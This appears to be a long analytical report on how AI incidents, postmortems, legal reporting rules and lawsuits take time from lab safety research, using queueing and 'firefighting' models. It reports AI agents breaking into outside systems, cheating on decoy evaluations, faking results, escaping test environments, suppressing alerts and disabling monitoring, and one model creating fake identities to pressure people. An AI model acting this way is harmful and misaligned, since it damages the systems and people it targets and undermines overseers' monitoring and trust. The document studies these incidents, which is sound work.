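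One result of the investigation was a new evaluation built from ExploitGym's hardest tasks, with decoy targets to detect models that try to cheat instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, pursued the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, though OpenAI designed this test around a failure it already knew about.

Counting the people who moved is harder, because OpenAI didn't say how many staff it redirected or which teams they came from. The pause in training suggests that many came from capabilities work, because it left some of those people with less to do. The company was also reorganising at the time. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said it had changed only one leadership position, according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding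 its preparedness team*. If a member of that team changed jobs that summer, either the reorganisation or the incident could be the reason.

The evidence that researchers were diverted from planned work is still stronger here than in any of the earlier cases except the work on distress. At least one named safety researcher worked on the investigation, and the company's own statements imply that safety experiments stopped for a time. But OpenAI also moved people and computing power towards safety, so safety work as a whole probably grew that summer, even though some planned projects were delayed. The added staff don't make up for a delayed project when they work on something else, such as building monitors.

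### One company's failure, several companies' work

The victims and suppliers were the first outsiders to lose time. Hugging Face's security team had contained the attack and begun to reconstruct it before anyone there knew OpenAI's agents were responsible. JFrog, which makes the software service the agents exploited, had to reproduce and fix the flaws.

According to The Decoder, the incident prompted other labs across the industry to review their own records. In its review, Anthropic found the first three break-ins by its Claude models. Safety researchers very likely worked on the investigation that followed.

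Anthropic and OpenAI had similar failures, and each spent staff time on an investigation, but that summer only OpenAI also halted major training runs. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the sort of misbehaviour that might require a pause.

Meta disclosed in early August that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system. *OpenAI tightens controls* (2026), a news article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, reports that an independent testing company had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet. In such a case, the tester has to do part of the repair, and the lab has to review how it supervises testers. The article also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Anthropic's Mythos model had created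 fake online identities to pressure people into approving malicious changes to an open-source project.

Axios wrote that every major AI lab had reported recent cyber incidents, which would include Google, but there is no detailed public account of a Google incident comparable to OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

The failures at Anthropic and Meta came from their own faulty test environments, not from OpenAI's failure. OpenAI's disclosure in July mainly affected when people looked for them. Without it, Anthropic might have found its three cases months later or not at all, and more could have happened in the meantime. The reviews were worth doing, but several labs had to carry them out at short notice in the same few weeks.

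Labs may face much more of this work. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. METR also wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, which OpenAI did not allow in August. Such investigations would find causes that researchers can't find in a six-day visit, but they would also take more of the lab's own researchers' time.

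## Postmortems, mandatory reports and lawsuits

After an incident, a lab also has to explain the failure to outsiders, which can take much longer than fixing it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. By late November, OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over the break-in, and the Australian parliament had published emails about a related one.

### What a good postmortem contains

A good postmortem has four parts: a timeline, the cause, an explanation of why the company's checks missed the problem, and the changes the company promises. Communications staff can put the timeline together from logs and messages, and managers can list the changes. Explaining the cause and why the checks missed it requires someone who understands the model.

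To explain the GPT-4o sycophancy, for example, the writer had to know how several reward signals interact in training and how strongly early findings supported each suspected cause. Otherwise, the writer would probably present a guess as fact or leave the cause vague. Explaining why the tests missed the sycophancy is just as hard, because the writer must know what each test can detect.

A postmortem can also commit a company to new work. In its post of 2 May 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had learned how many people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. This had not been a primary focus, but the company said it would become a more meaningful part of its safety work. By that autumn, the subject was taking up much of one research team's time.

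### Three companies' accounts compared

Anthropic's best-known postmortem of 2025 concerned quality, whereas OpenAI and xAI were explaining bad behaviour. In August and early September, users complained that Claude models' answers had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reported that three separate infrastructure bugs were the cause. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reported that some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often.

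The longest-running bug affected a small percentage of requests to one model from 5 August to 4 September, according to a notice quoted by Willison (2025). Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that by 12 September the company had found the causes, deployed fixes and promised a technical postmortem for the following week. It published the postmortem on 17 September.

| Account | Days since the fault began | Days since the fix | Cause | Why checks missed it |
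|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 29 April 2025 | 5 | 0 | One general reason | Not explained |
| OpenAI, 2 May 2025 | 8 | 3 | Several training changes, as an early assessment | Explained test by test |
| xAI, 11 July 2025 | 4 | 3 | Three lines in old instructions | Hardly explained |
| Anthropic, 17 September 2025 | 43 | 5 | Three bugs, in technical detail | Admits that staff noticed too late |

All four accounts appeared within five days of the fix, if the shutdown of the @grok bot is counted as xAI's fix, as in the table. Anthropic's account appeared 43 days after the fault began, mainly because the bugs were hard to find. Writing it took only a small part of that time.

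With a few more days, OpenAI wrote a fuller second post that described how it tests its models and why it overruled its own testers. Willison called the first post "relatively thin" and was delighted with the second. xAI gave the most exact account of the cause but wrote little about why its checks had failed.

Some users suspected Anthropic of saving money by making Claude worse at busy times, but the company denied ever reducing quality because of demand or server load. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it does not usually share so much detail about its infrastructure, but that the scope and complexity of the problems justified it.

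None of these accounts shows that safety researchers lost time. Anthropic's account appeared on its engineering blog and dealt with servers and software, so engineers probably did most of the work. OpenAI's long post is credited only to "OpenAI", and model-behaviour or post-training staff may have written it.

### Reports that the law requires

The companies chose to publish those accounts. Since then, California and the European Union have introduced rules on reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

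California's law, SB 53, applies to companies that train the largest models and took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI legislation, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, leads to actual harm
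- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The EU's rules are in a voluntary code of practice. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, or they can show compliance in other ways (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's obligations since 2 August 2026. The deadlines below come from the Act and the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (European Commission).

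| Rules | Incident | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| California | The same, with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after the company learns that its model was involved |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
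| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

A California incident report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. Deciding whether an incident qualifies can be much harder than writing the report. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody, so it would probably count only under the fourth heading. Someone would have to judge whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, whether the evaluation was designed to provoke that, and whether the episode showed a higher catastrophic risk. A safety researcher is better placed than a lawyer to answer most of these questions.

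The EU code requires much more analysis. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the company is doing about it. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must include a root cause analysis, which is the hard part of a postmortem. It describes the model's outputs, the inputs and other factors that led to them, and any safeguards that failed. Companies must also keep the records for at least five years.

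The code also covers incidents that California leaves out. A company with good reason to suspect that its model led to someone's death must report it within ten days, and serious harm to mental health is also reportable. For a chatbot that over a million people a week talk to about suicide, this duty could create a steady stream of investigations, depending on how the authorities interpret "led to".

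The California law also adds some routine work. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about such risks, although the law protects statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Violations can cost up to $1 million each, according to CalMatters (2025). This gives companies a good reason to have both a lawyer and a researcher check every sentence they publish about a serious incident.

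### Eighty-four days to notify Australia

Under both sets of rules, reports go to the authorities rather than to the organisation that a model has attacked. Australia's complaint against OpenAI was about notice to the attacked organisation.

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent with a task about medical spending broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that the company had taken "way too long", according to the Associated Press' *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). He also called the way OpenAI notified the government unacceptable, since it had emailed a department's generic address. The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information.

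Emails released by the Australian parliament in November explain part of the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". So OpenAI may have needed up to eight weeks to find the breach, but it then waited another four weeks to report it. The second delay is much harder to excuse, because sending an email is easier than searching billions of runs.

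The government was slow too. Its staff noticed the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach only after nine days. Another Information Age article, about Australian agencies, is headlined *Govt agencies taking three months to report data breaches* (2026).

OpenAI's work continued after the email. Officials were not confident that they understood what the agent had done until the company gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised again before a parliamentary committee in October, as White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. The security team and an executive did the visible work. Researchers may have helped prepare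 the briefing, but no public account mentions them.

### What lawsuits demand of technical staff

Lawyers handle most of a lawsuit, but they depend on technical staff for the evidence. The first demand is usually to preserve records. In early August 2026, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to keep all materials "relating in any way" to the Hugging Face intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Such a demand can cover logs, transcripts, draft analyses and staff messages, so engineers have to suspend routine deletion and researchers cannot tidy up their own files.

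Subpoenas and lawsuits require someone to find and explain records. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, on 24 August. California served its own on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. To produce such a count, staff must search old test runs and decide which cases to include. OpenAI may have concealed the other incidents, or it may not have finished investigating some of them or may have thought them too minor to publish.

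California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and endangered people by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major lab had identified. A spokesperson pointed to the company's detailed technical report and stronger safeguards, and to the independent inquiry.

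The state is seeking $2,500 from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, for every proven violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, which is very little for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices under court order. Technical staff would have to make those changes and show the court that they worked.

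The lawsuit may also require testimony. In American civil cases, lawyers can question witnesses under oath before trial, and the people who investigated the agents are obvious candidates. Preparing to testify can take days. There is no public record of any OpenAI researcher testifying in the California case, which is only a few weeks old.

Lawsuits may have a longer-lasting effect on what researchers write. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's own publications against it. One was an October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Another, a research report published a month later, found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Safety researchers are supposed to publish findings like these. If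 their work can become evidence against their employer, lawyers will want to review more of it, and researchers may write less down. That would slow both planned research and reactive work, though no public evidence shows that it has happened yet.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team at about the time California served its subpoena. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, were researchers who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's inquiry. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October.

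OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust their work required. It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It has not published the details, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident.

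The former employees replied in a joint letter on 8 October, denying that they had leaked concerns to The Information about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model or done anything wrong in their contact with METR. Korbak said the company had explained the dismissal only verbally, as a response to how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak added. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and that IT had not acted on her request to remove it.

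Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this on the public evidence. A company has a legitimate interest in controlling what information it releases during an investigation, and an outside inquiry makes the limits less clear because the contact person has to share sensitive material every day. But if Korbak's account is right, OpenAI punished a researcher over a task it had assigned. Legal protections may not help much in such a case. The EU code, for example, says that in a healthy company staff can report serious risks to the authorities without retaliation, but METR is not an authority.

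Both safety researchers in this case were doing reactive work, and one had the job of explaining an incident to outsiders. OpenAI then lost both, along with whatever planned research they would have done there. The letter warned that the dismissals were making other employees afraid to speak up, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. If colleagues now avoid such assignments, the next inquiry will be slower and will depend on people who know less about the models.

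### Whether public accounts are worth the time

A lab has to diagnose a failure anyway, so publishing an account of it mainly adds the work of writing, checking and answering questions. The account may also help other labs. Suppose it takes four researchers two weeks, or eight person-weeks, and a similar incident would take another lab 40 person-weeks to handle. If five other labs read the account, it saves time overall as long as each has more than a 4% chance of avoiding such an incident because of it.

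These numbers are invented, but they show why labs may publish too little. The lab that writes the account does all the work and takes on the legal risk, while its competitors get most of the benefit.

The best evidence that disclosing incidents helps other labs is Anthropic's search of its own records after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026. OpenAI's brief early notice was enough to prompt the search. The full technical report came five weeks later and took far more work, but a lab that wants to prevent the same failure needs its detail about causes. It is unclear how much other labs learned from the 2025 postmortems. OpenAI's explanation of how user ratings can encourage flattery should be useful to any company that trains on such ratings, but no lab is known to have changed its training because of it. Anthropic's postmortem probably taught other labs less, because the bugs it described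 arose in Anthropic's own infrastructure.

Mandatory reports do less to spread such lessons because most of their contents stay confidential. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, according to the statute's text on the legal website Counsel Stack. Other labs will have to rely on an annual summary with the companies' names removed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary as due on 1 January 2027.

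## Why unplanned work delays research by more than the hours it takes

Investigations, postmortems and legal requests often delay planned research by more than the hours they take. People need time to pick up interrupted work, their colleagues may have to wait for them, and the next failure can get through because nobody had time to write a test that would catch it.

No lab has published the figures needed to measure these effects, so the calculations below use invented numbers. They are based on studies of office workers, engineers and factory staff, not AI safety researchers. Those studies can explain how such delays arise, but they don't show that any lab's safety researchers were diverted.

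### Counting the hours

Suppose a safety research team has 12 members who each work 46 weeks a year, which gives it 552 person-weeks. Five members work full time on an incident for three weeks, which takes 15 person-weeks. Two others spend half their time on it for ten weeks, which adds 10 more. The total is 25 person-weeks, or about 4.5% of the team's year.

If the team could share the work of an incident equally, each member would lose only about two weeks. In practice, five people leave their projects at the same time for three weeks, which is about a sixth of a four-month project, the length that Anthropic sets for its research fellows. Four such incidents in a year would take 18% of the team's time.

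The 25 person-weeks may also include work the team would have done anyway. If the incident was about sycophancy and one of the five had already planned to build sycophancy tests that quarter, some of that person's time on the incident also went toward the planned project. The direct hours are therefore an upper limit on the research time the incident took, but the delay it caused could be longer.

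### Restarting a project, or waiting for someone else

The best-known field studies of interrupted work come from Gloria Mark and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine. In *No Task Left Behind?* (2005), Mark, González and Harris followed 24 analysts, software developers and managers at a financial services company for more than 700 hours. Participants worked on one project for an average of 11 minutes before they switched or someone interrupted them, and 57% of these stretches ended in an interruption.

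The staff did not mind some interruptions, and a question about the project they were already working on could even help. The disruptive ones made them switch to a different project, especially to solve a critical problem. One worker described forgetting which test they had last run and running it again.

In an interview with Gallup, Mark said that workers in this research returned to about 82% of interrupted tasks on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds. People often quote this figure as the time needed to regain concentration, but workers usually did two other tasks before returning, so most of the 23 minutes was spent on something else. Reorienting took additional time.

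Office work is fragmented even without a crisis. In González and Mark's *Constant, Constant, Multi-tasking Craziness* (2004), an earlier study of 14 people at the same company, each person worked on about ten projects a day, for about 12 minutes at a time. Comparing a week of incident work with a week of unbroken research would be wrong, because few people have unbroken weeks.

Neither study covers an absence of three weeks. In laboratory experiments, people resume a task more slowly after a longer interruption and more quickly if they could stop at a natural break. An incident lasts for weeks and rarely begins at a natural break, so researchers probably need more time to restart afterwards than the office workers did, though how much more is unknown.

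Suppose each of the five full-time people in the example needs a week to get back into a project, because they have to reread their notes, check which results still hold and repair code that has stopped working. The two half-time people each lose half a day a week to switching back and forth. Together, these delays raise the time lost to the incident from 25 to 32 person-weeks, or 5.8% of the team's year.

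How much an incident disrupts research depends partly on its subject. A sycophancy researcher who investigates a flattering model stays close to familiar questions and may come back with useful data. An interpretability researcher who spends the same three weeks collecting logs for lawyers has to switch to unrelated work, the kind of switch that the office workers Mark studied found most disruptive.

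An incident can also slow down project members who never worked on it. Suppose three people share a project, but only one knows how to run its training code. If that person spends three weeks on an incident and the other two can do only half their normal work, the project loses six person-weeks instead of three. Incidents are likely to involve such people, because the person who knows a model best is the obvious one to ask why it misbehaved. At OpenAI in 2026, researchers still investigating the Hugging Face break-in also had to answer the outside investigators' questions.

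Timing can lengthen the delay further. If a three-week absence makes a researcher miss a booked week on a computing cluster, and the next free week is six weeks later, the result is delayed by six weeks. But if a month-long training run has just started and needs little attention, the researcher can help with an incident for three weeks and still have the result on time.

### Queues for shared services

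Many research projects depend on a team that serves the whole company, such as one that runs safety evaluations on request. When an incident takes people from that team, everyone else waits longer, and the wait can grow by a much larger percentage than the team shrinks.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for this. Let λ be the average number of requests that arrive each day and μ the average number that the team can complete in a day if it always has work. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and vary randomly in length, and that the team handles one at a time in order of arrival. The average time from a request to its result is then

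1/(μ − λ).

If 0.8 requests arrive each day and the team can complete one a day, the average time from a request's arrival to its completion is 1/0.2, or 5 days. If an incident cuts the team's capacity by 10%, to 0.9 requests a day, the average rises to 1/0.1, or 10 days. The table shows the average time at other capacities, still with 0.8 requests arriving each day. Utilisation is the share of the team's capacity that those requests use.

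| Requests the team can complete per day | Utilisation | Average time to a result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 67% | 2.5 days |
| 1.0 | 80% | 5 days |
| 0.9 | 89% | 10 days |
| 0.85 | 94% | 20 days |
| 0.8 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Most of the increase is waiting. When capacity falls from 1 test a day to 0.9, the average test takes 1.1 days instead of 1. But requests arrive unevenly, so on some days the team has nothing to do and on others it gets several at once. It can clear the backlog only with spare capacity, and the 10% cut in total capacity halves that.

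The formula gives a long-run average, and a small cut has to last for months before the average wait gets close to its new level. The doubling from 5 to 10 days therefore better describes the effect of a permanent new duty, such as a share in an on-call rota, than that of a single incident.

Suppose a single incident cuts the team's capacity from 1 request a day to 0.4 for three working weeks. In those 15 days, 12 requests arrive and the team completes 6, so the backlog grows by 6. When everyone returns, the team can complete only 0.2 more requests a day than arrive, so it needs another 30 working days to clear the extra backlog. Other teams therefore face longer waits for nine weeks, although the incident lasted three. If the team could normally complete 1.2 requests a day, it would clear the same backlog in 15 working days.

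Real evaluation teams differ from the formula in several ways. They have more than one member, so they can work on several requests at once, which usually shortens the wait. But an incident also creates urgent requests to reproduce the fault or check a repair, and if those go first, planned research waits longer than the average. Managers can also protect research by giving it priority, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first.

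The formula fits this kind of service because outsiders send in many similar requests and somebody is waiting for each result. It fits open-ended research less well, because a researcher chooses the next question and can drop it if early results look poor. An idea can sit in a notebook for a month without necessarily holding anyone up, and it makes little sense to expect a fixed number of completed ideas per week. Queues therefore affect research mainly when a project needs something from a shared service, even if the project's own staff had nothing to do with the incident.

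### When incidents crowd out prevention

A backlog disappears once the team has enough capacity again. A more serious problem arises if incident work displaces the work that would have prevented later incidents. In *Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development* (2001), Nelson Repenning, a management researcher at MIT, examined this problem at companies that design manufactured goods. He uses "fire fighting" for the unplanned use of engineers and other resources to fix problems discovered late in a product's development. He wanted to know why many companies do it all the time even though managers agree that it is harmful.

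Two equations, much simpler than Repenning's own, capture the basic idea. Let C be the total work a team can do in a quarter, I the number of incidents in that quarter, and c the work that each incident takes. The team spends whatever is left on prevention, P:

P = C − cI

Without any prevention, there would be a incidents in the next quarter. Each unit of prevention avoids b of them:

next quarter's incidents = a − bP

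Putting the first equation into the second gives

next quarter's incidents = (a − bC) + bcI.

The product bc is the number of additional incidents next quarter caused by one additional incident this quarter. The effect of a bad quarter fades if bc is below 1 and grows each quarter if it is above 1, as an epidemic grows when each patient infects more than one other person.

Suppose two teams each have 100 units of capacity a quarter, and each incident takes 10 units (c) away from planned work. The first team would have 7 incidents a quarter if it did no planned work (a), and each unit of planned work prevents 0.05 incidents (b). For the second team, a is 11.2 and b is 0.12. Each incident therefore displaces enough planned work to cause bc further incidents, which is 0.5 for the first team and 1.2 for the second. Both teams normally have four incidents a quarter, but then the first has a very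 bad quarter with eight and the second has a slightly bad one with five.

| Quarter | First team (bc = 0.5) | Second team (bc = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 |
| Bad quarter | 8 | 5 |
| One quarter later | 6 | 5.2 |
| Two quarters later | 5 | 5.44 |
| Three quarters later | 4.5 | 5.73 |

The first team soon returns almost to normal even though its incidents had doubled, while the second gets steadily worse after a single additional incident. Ten quarters after that incident, the second team would be spending all its time on incidents and none on prevention. The equations no longer apply beyond that point, because time spent on prevention can't be negative.

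Before the bad quarter, the two teams had the same number of incidents. Each unit of the second team's prevention work avoids more than twice as many incidents as the first team's, so the second team loses more when it has to stop that work. The same loop can also reduce incidents. If the second team had three incidents in one quarter instead of four, it would have 2.8 in the next and about 2.6 in the one after. Temporary help at the right moment could therefore have a lasting benefit.

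### Repenning's model and the evidence from factories

Repenning models a company that launches one product a year and spends two years developing each, so it always has two in development. Engineers spend the first year on preparatory work, such as finding out what customers need, and the second designing and testing the product. When time is short, they prioritize the product closer to launch.

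Skipping the preparation has no effect on this year's product but leads to more design errors in next year's. In the model, engineers get 18.75% of design tasks wrong if they did all the preparation and 75% if they did none. Correcting those errors takes time away from preparing the following product, so the problem can pass from one product to the next.

Repenning simulated a company whose workload rose for one year and then returned to normal. The company recovered from a 20% increase, but after a 25% increase it permanently did less preparation and launched products with more defects.

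This is because the model has a tipping point. In a simplified version, a company that completes 60% of its preparation one year completes about 70% the next and almost 95% the year after. A company that completes only 40% completes about 25% the next year, and even less after that. The tipping point lies between 40% and 60%. As a company gets closer to full capacity, the tipping point rises, so a smaller shock can push the company below it.

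Both outcomes can last because the amount of work required depends on how much preparation the engineers do. At Repenning's settings, a product without defects requires about 2,030 tasks a year if they do all the preparation, but 6,000 if they do none. The company can complete 3,600, so it has plenty of time if it keeps doing the preparation but far too little once it stops.

But firefighting does not always lead to more firefighting. If the company could complete more than 6,000 tasks a year, it would recover from any temporary shock, though Repenning notes that it would then need so many engineers that it would gain nothing from the efficiency of good preparation. The loop also fails to start if preparation takes more work than it saves, which Repenning considers unlikely in product development. The 20% and 25% thresholds depend on the chosen settings and are not estimates of how large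 a shock an AI lab could absorb.

The model came from more than five years of field research at large American manufacturers, described in *Past the Tipping Point* (Repenning, Gonçalves and Black, 2001). The research began with case studies of four companies, one of which then let the researchers follow three years of product launches.

One example from that research, Project X, started late at a maker of recreational products. The team rushed the preparation, and prototypes revealed serious flaws. Developers then worked almost without a break for months and carried parts to the testing stations by hand. The product launched on time, and the company was pleased. But the rescue had taken engineers from other projects, and managers didn't change those projects' schedules. The later products entered the design stage with poorly developed concepts, which made more rescues necessary.

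Project X illustrates the mechanism well, but it cannot prove that the company had a tipping point. The researchers built their models partly from these same cases, so the cases can't independently test the models. There was also no similar company that had avoided the rescue for comparison.

The evidence closest to AI labs comes from *The time famine* (Perlow, 1999), a study of a group of software engineers under intense pressure to get a product to market. According to Repenning, the study found that crisis management had become their normal way of working and was a main source of low productivity. Software engineers are a closer match for AI researchers than machine designers are, but one group at one company is still weak evidence.

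Better figures come from factory maintenance. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) describes how the chemical company Du Pont spent 10% to 30% more on maintenance, relative to plant value, than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran 10% to 15% less of the time. Earlier cost cuts had reduced preventive maintenance, so more machines broke down, and repairing them left mechanics even less time for prevention.

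Du Pont then trained staff with a game that simulated this cycle and set up teams to remove the causes of breakdowns. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at the plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, but rose by an average of 7% at 23 comparable plants that had not adopted it. This comparison makes Du Pont stronger evidence than Project X, although the plants that chose to join may already have had better managers.

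A BP oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, began using the same approach in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, because staff had to keep repairing breakdowns while they started working to prevent them. But pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. One team fixed a problem that wasted butane and cost $1.5 million a year. The repair took two weeks and $5,000, and members of the team had known how to do it for eight years.

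When an AI lab promises new evaluations after an incident, its workload rises at first. Someone has to design, check and maintain the tests before they prevent anything, and the people who can do this may still be busy with the incident. Repenning and colleagues warn that new tools can make matters worse in an overloaded organisation, because staff have to learn them on top of their normal work.

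Managers find the cycle hard to notice. When a factory skips maintenance, output rises and the machines still run well for a while, which Repenning and Sterman call a "grace period". Staff may also hide what they have given up. If a manager demands six more hours of work a week, workers might find two by taking fewer breaks and four by dropping training and improvement work. The manager sees all six hours and concludes that the pressure worked. Companies then promote the people who rescued a project, while those who prevented a crisis have nothing to show for it.

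The obvious remedies may do little. *Why Firefighting Is Never Enough* (Black and Repenning, 2001), a follow-up to the model, found that the policies the studied company was already considering had rather little effect on the problem. Repenning and colleagues recommend keeping some staff time unassigned and revising the plans of every affected project when one gets into trouble. For a research team, revising plans would mean admitting at the start of an incident that some results will come later than planned. Labs can also limit the load with caps and rotations.

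### Where the comparison with factories fails

The firefighting loop occurs only when the work a team skips would have helped prevent its next problems. This is true of some safety work at AI labs. If incident work delays a sycophancy test, for example, the next model may flatter its users and cause another incident within months. Delaying monitoring or checks on system prompt changes can have the same effect.

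Much alignment research does not prevent next quarter's incidents. If the "sleeper agents" study of hidden bad behaviour had taken three months longer, for example, chatbots would not have insulted more users in the meantime. In the two equations, b is close to zero for such work, which makes bc close to zero too, so neglecting the work can't set off a spiral of incidents.

Nobody gets an early signal that a lab has neglected planned research for too long. A lab that puts off research on deceptive models may see no change until it has a model capable of deceiving it, and by then the research may come too late. A car maker that skips preparation, by contrast, sees more defects the next year, even if its managers misunderstand the cause.

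This makes long-term research the easiest work to cut. Suppose a team with 100 units of capacity spends 40 on four incidents, 30 on near-term prevention and 30 on long-term research. Then it has six incidents, which take 60 units. If the team has learned to protect prevention, research falls from 30 units to 10. The number of incidents in the next quarter stays the same, so the decision looks like a success by the usual measures. Repenning's advice to protect prevention would not help here unless the lab also protected research that has no visible effect on incidents.

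AI labs can also delay launches and add staff, whereas Repenning's company has fixed launch dates and a fixed number of engineers. In 2026 OpenAI postponed part of the release of its Astra model, and both OpenAI and Anthropic moved staff to security and safety work. More staff can stop the loop, but newcomers first need explanations from the same few experts who are handling the incident.

Incident work at a lab can include prevention. In Repenning's model, correcting a defect in this year's product does nothing for the next one, but when a lab turns a failure into a permanent test, later AI models benefit. Suppose 3 of the 10 units that each incident takes go into tests that are as useful as planned prevention. The net loss is then 7 units per incident, bc for the second team falls from 1.2 to 0.84, and the loop no longer grows without limit.

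Incidents can increase even if a lab hasn't neglected prevention. The equations treat a, the number of incidents that would occur without any prevention, as constant, but at a real lab it rises when more people use the product or the company adds a risky feature, as xAI did when it built image editing into X. To tell whether reactive work is leading to more incidents, a lab would have to record how much work each incident took, what the staff postponed, and whether the postponed work would have prevented a later failure.

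## What is known about the research that was displaced

No AI lab is known to publish records of displaced research, and no public source names a planned safety study that a lab dropped because of an incident. The clearest signs of displacement are the safety experiments that OpenAI still had on hold in August 2026 and the year that Andrea Vallone's team spent on users in distress. The rest of the evidence is indirect and comes from staff accounts of their work, the number of papers labs publish, the goals labs miss, and the reasons people leave.

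### Working hours and job advertisements

A log of how safety researchers spend their time would be the best evidence, and labs are able to collect this kind of data. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) studied how AI was changing work at the company by surveying 132 of its engineers and researchers, holding 53 long interviews and examining records of how staff used Claude Code, its programming tool. The same methods could show how many days safety researchers lose to incidents.

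Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, has given one of the more detailed public accounts of how a safety team's work is changing. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) In December 2025 Shah told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that over the past year or two the team had needed more people who "just want to do the obvious thing and land it", and fewer who want to write a research paper about the ideal solution. Google's Gemini model has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change that makes it safer can unexpectedly interfere with the others. This is a shift from research to implementation, but Shah did not attribute it to incidents.

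Shah also said Google mostly handles safety problems in released models by adjusting filters outside the model, because the weights are much harder to change. If so, incidents at Google may take less of its safety researchers' time than the GPT-4o repair would have required, though Shah gave no figures.

Job advertisements describe duties but don't show how many hours staff spend on them. Google DeepMind's early 2025 advertisement, *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, describes Shah's team by its research themes, while Anthropic's advertisement for an enforcement manager mentions an on-call rota. The research group Epoch AI warns in *AI lab job postings* that a posting describes a role the company wants to fill, not its current staff, and that one posting may lead to ten hires or none. More advertisements for incident work would therefore show that a lab wants help with incidents,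 but not that its researchers had been doing that work.

### Counting papers

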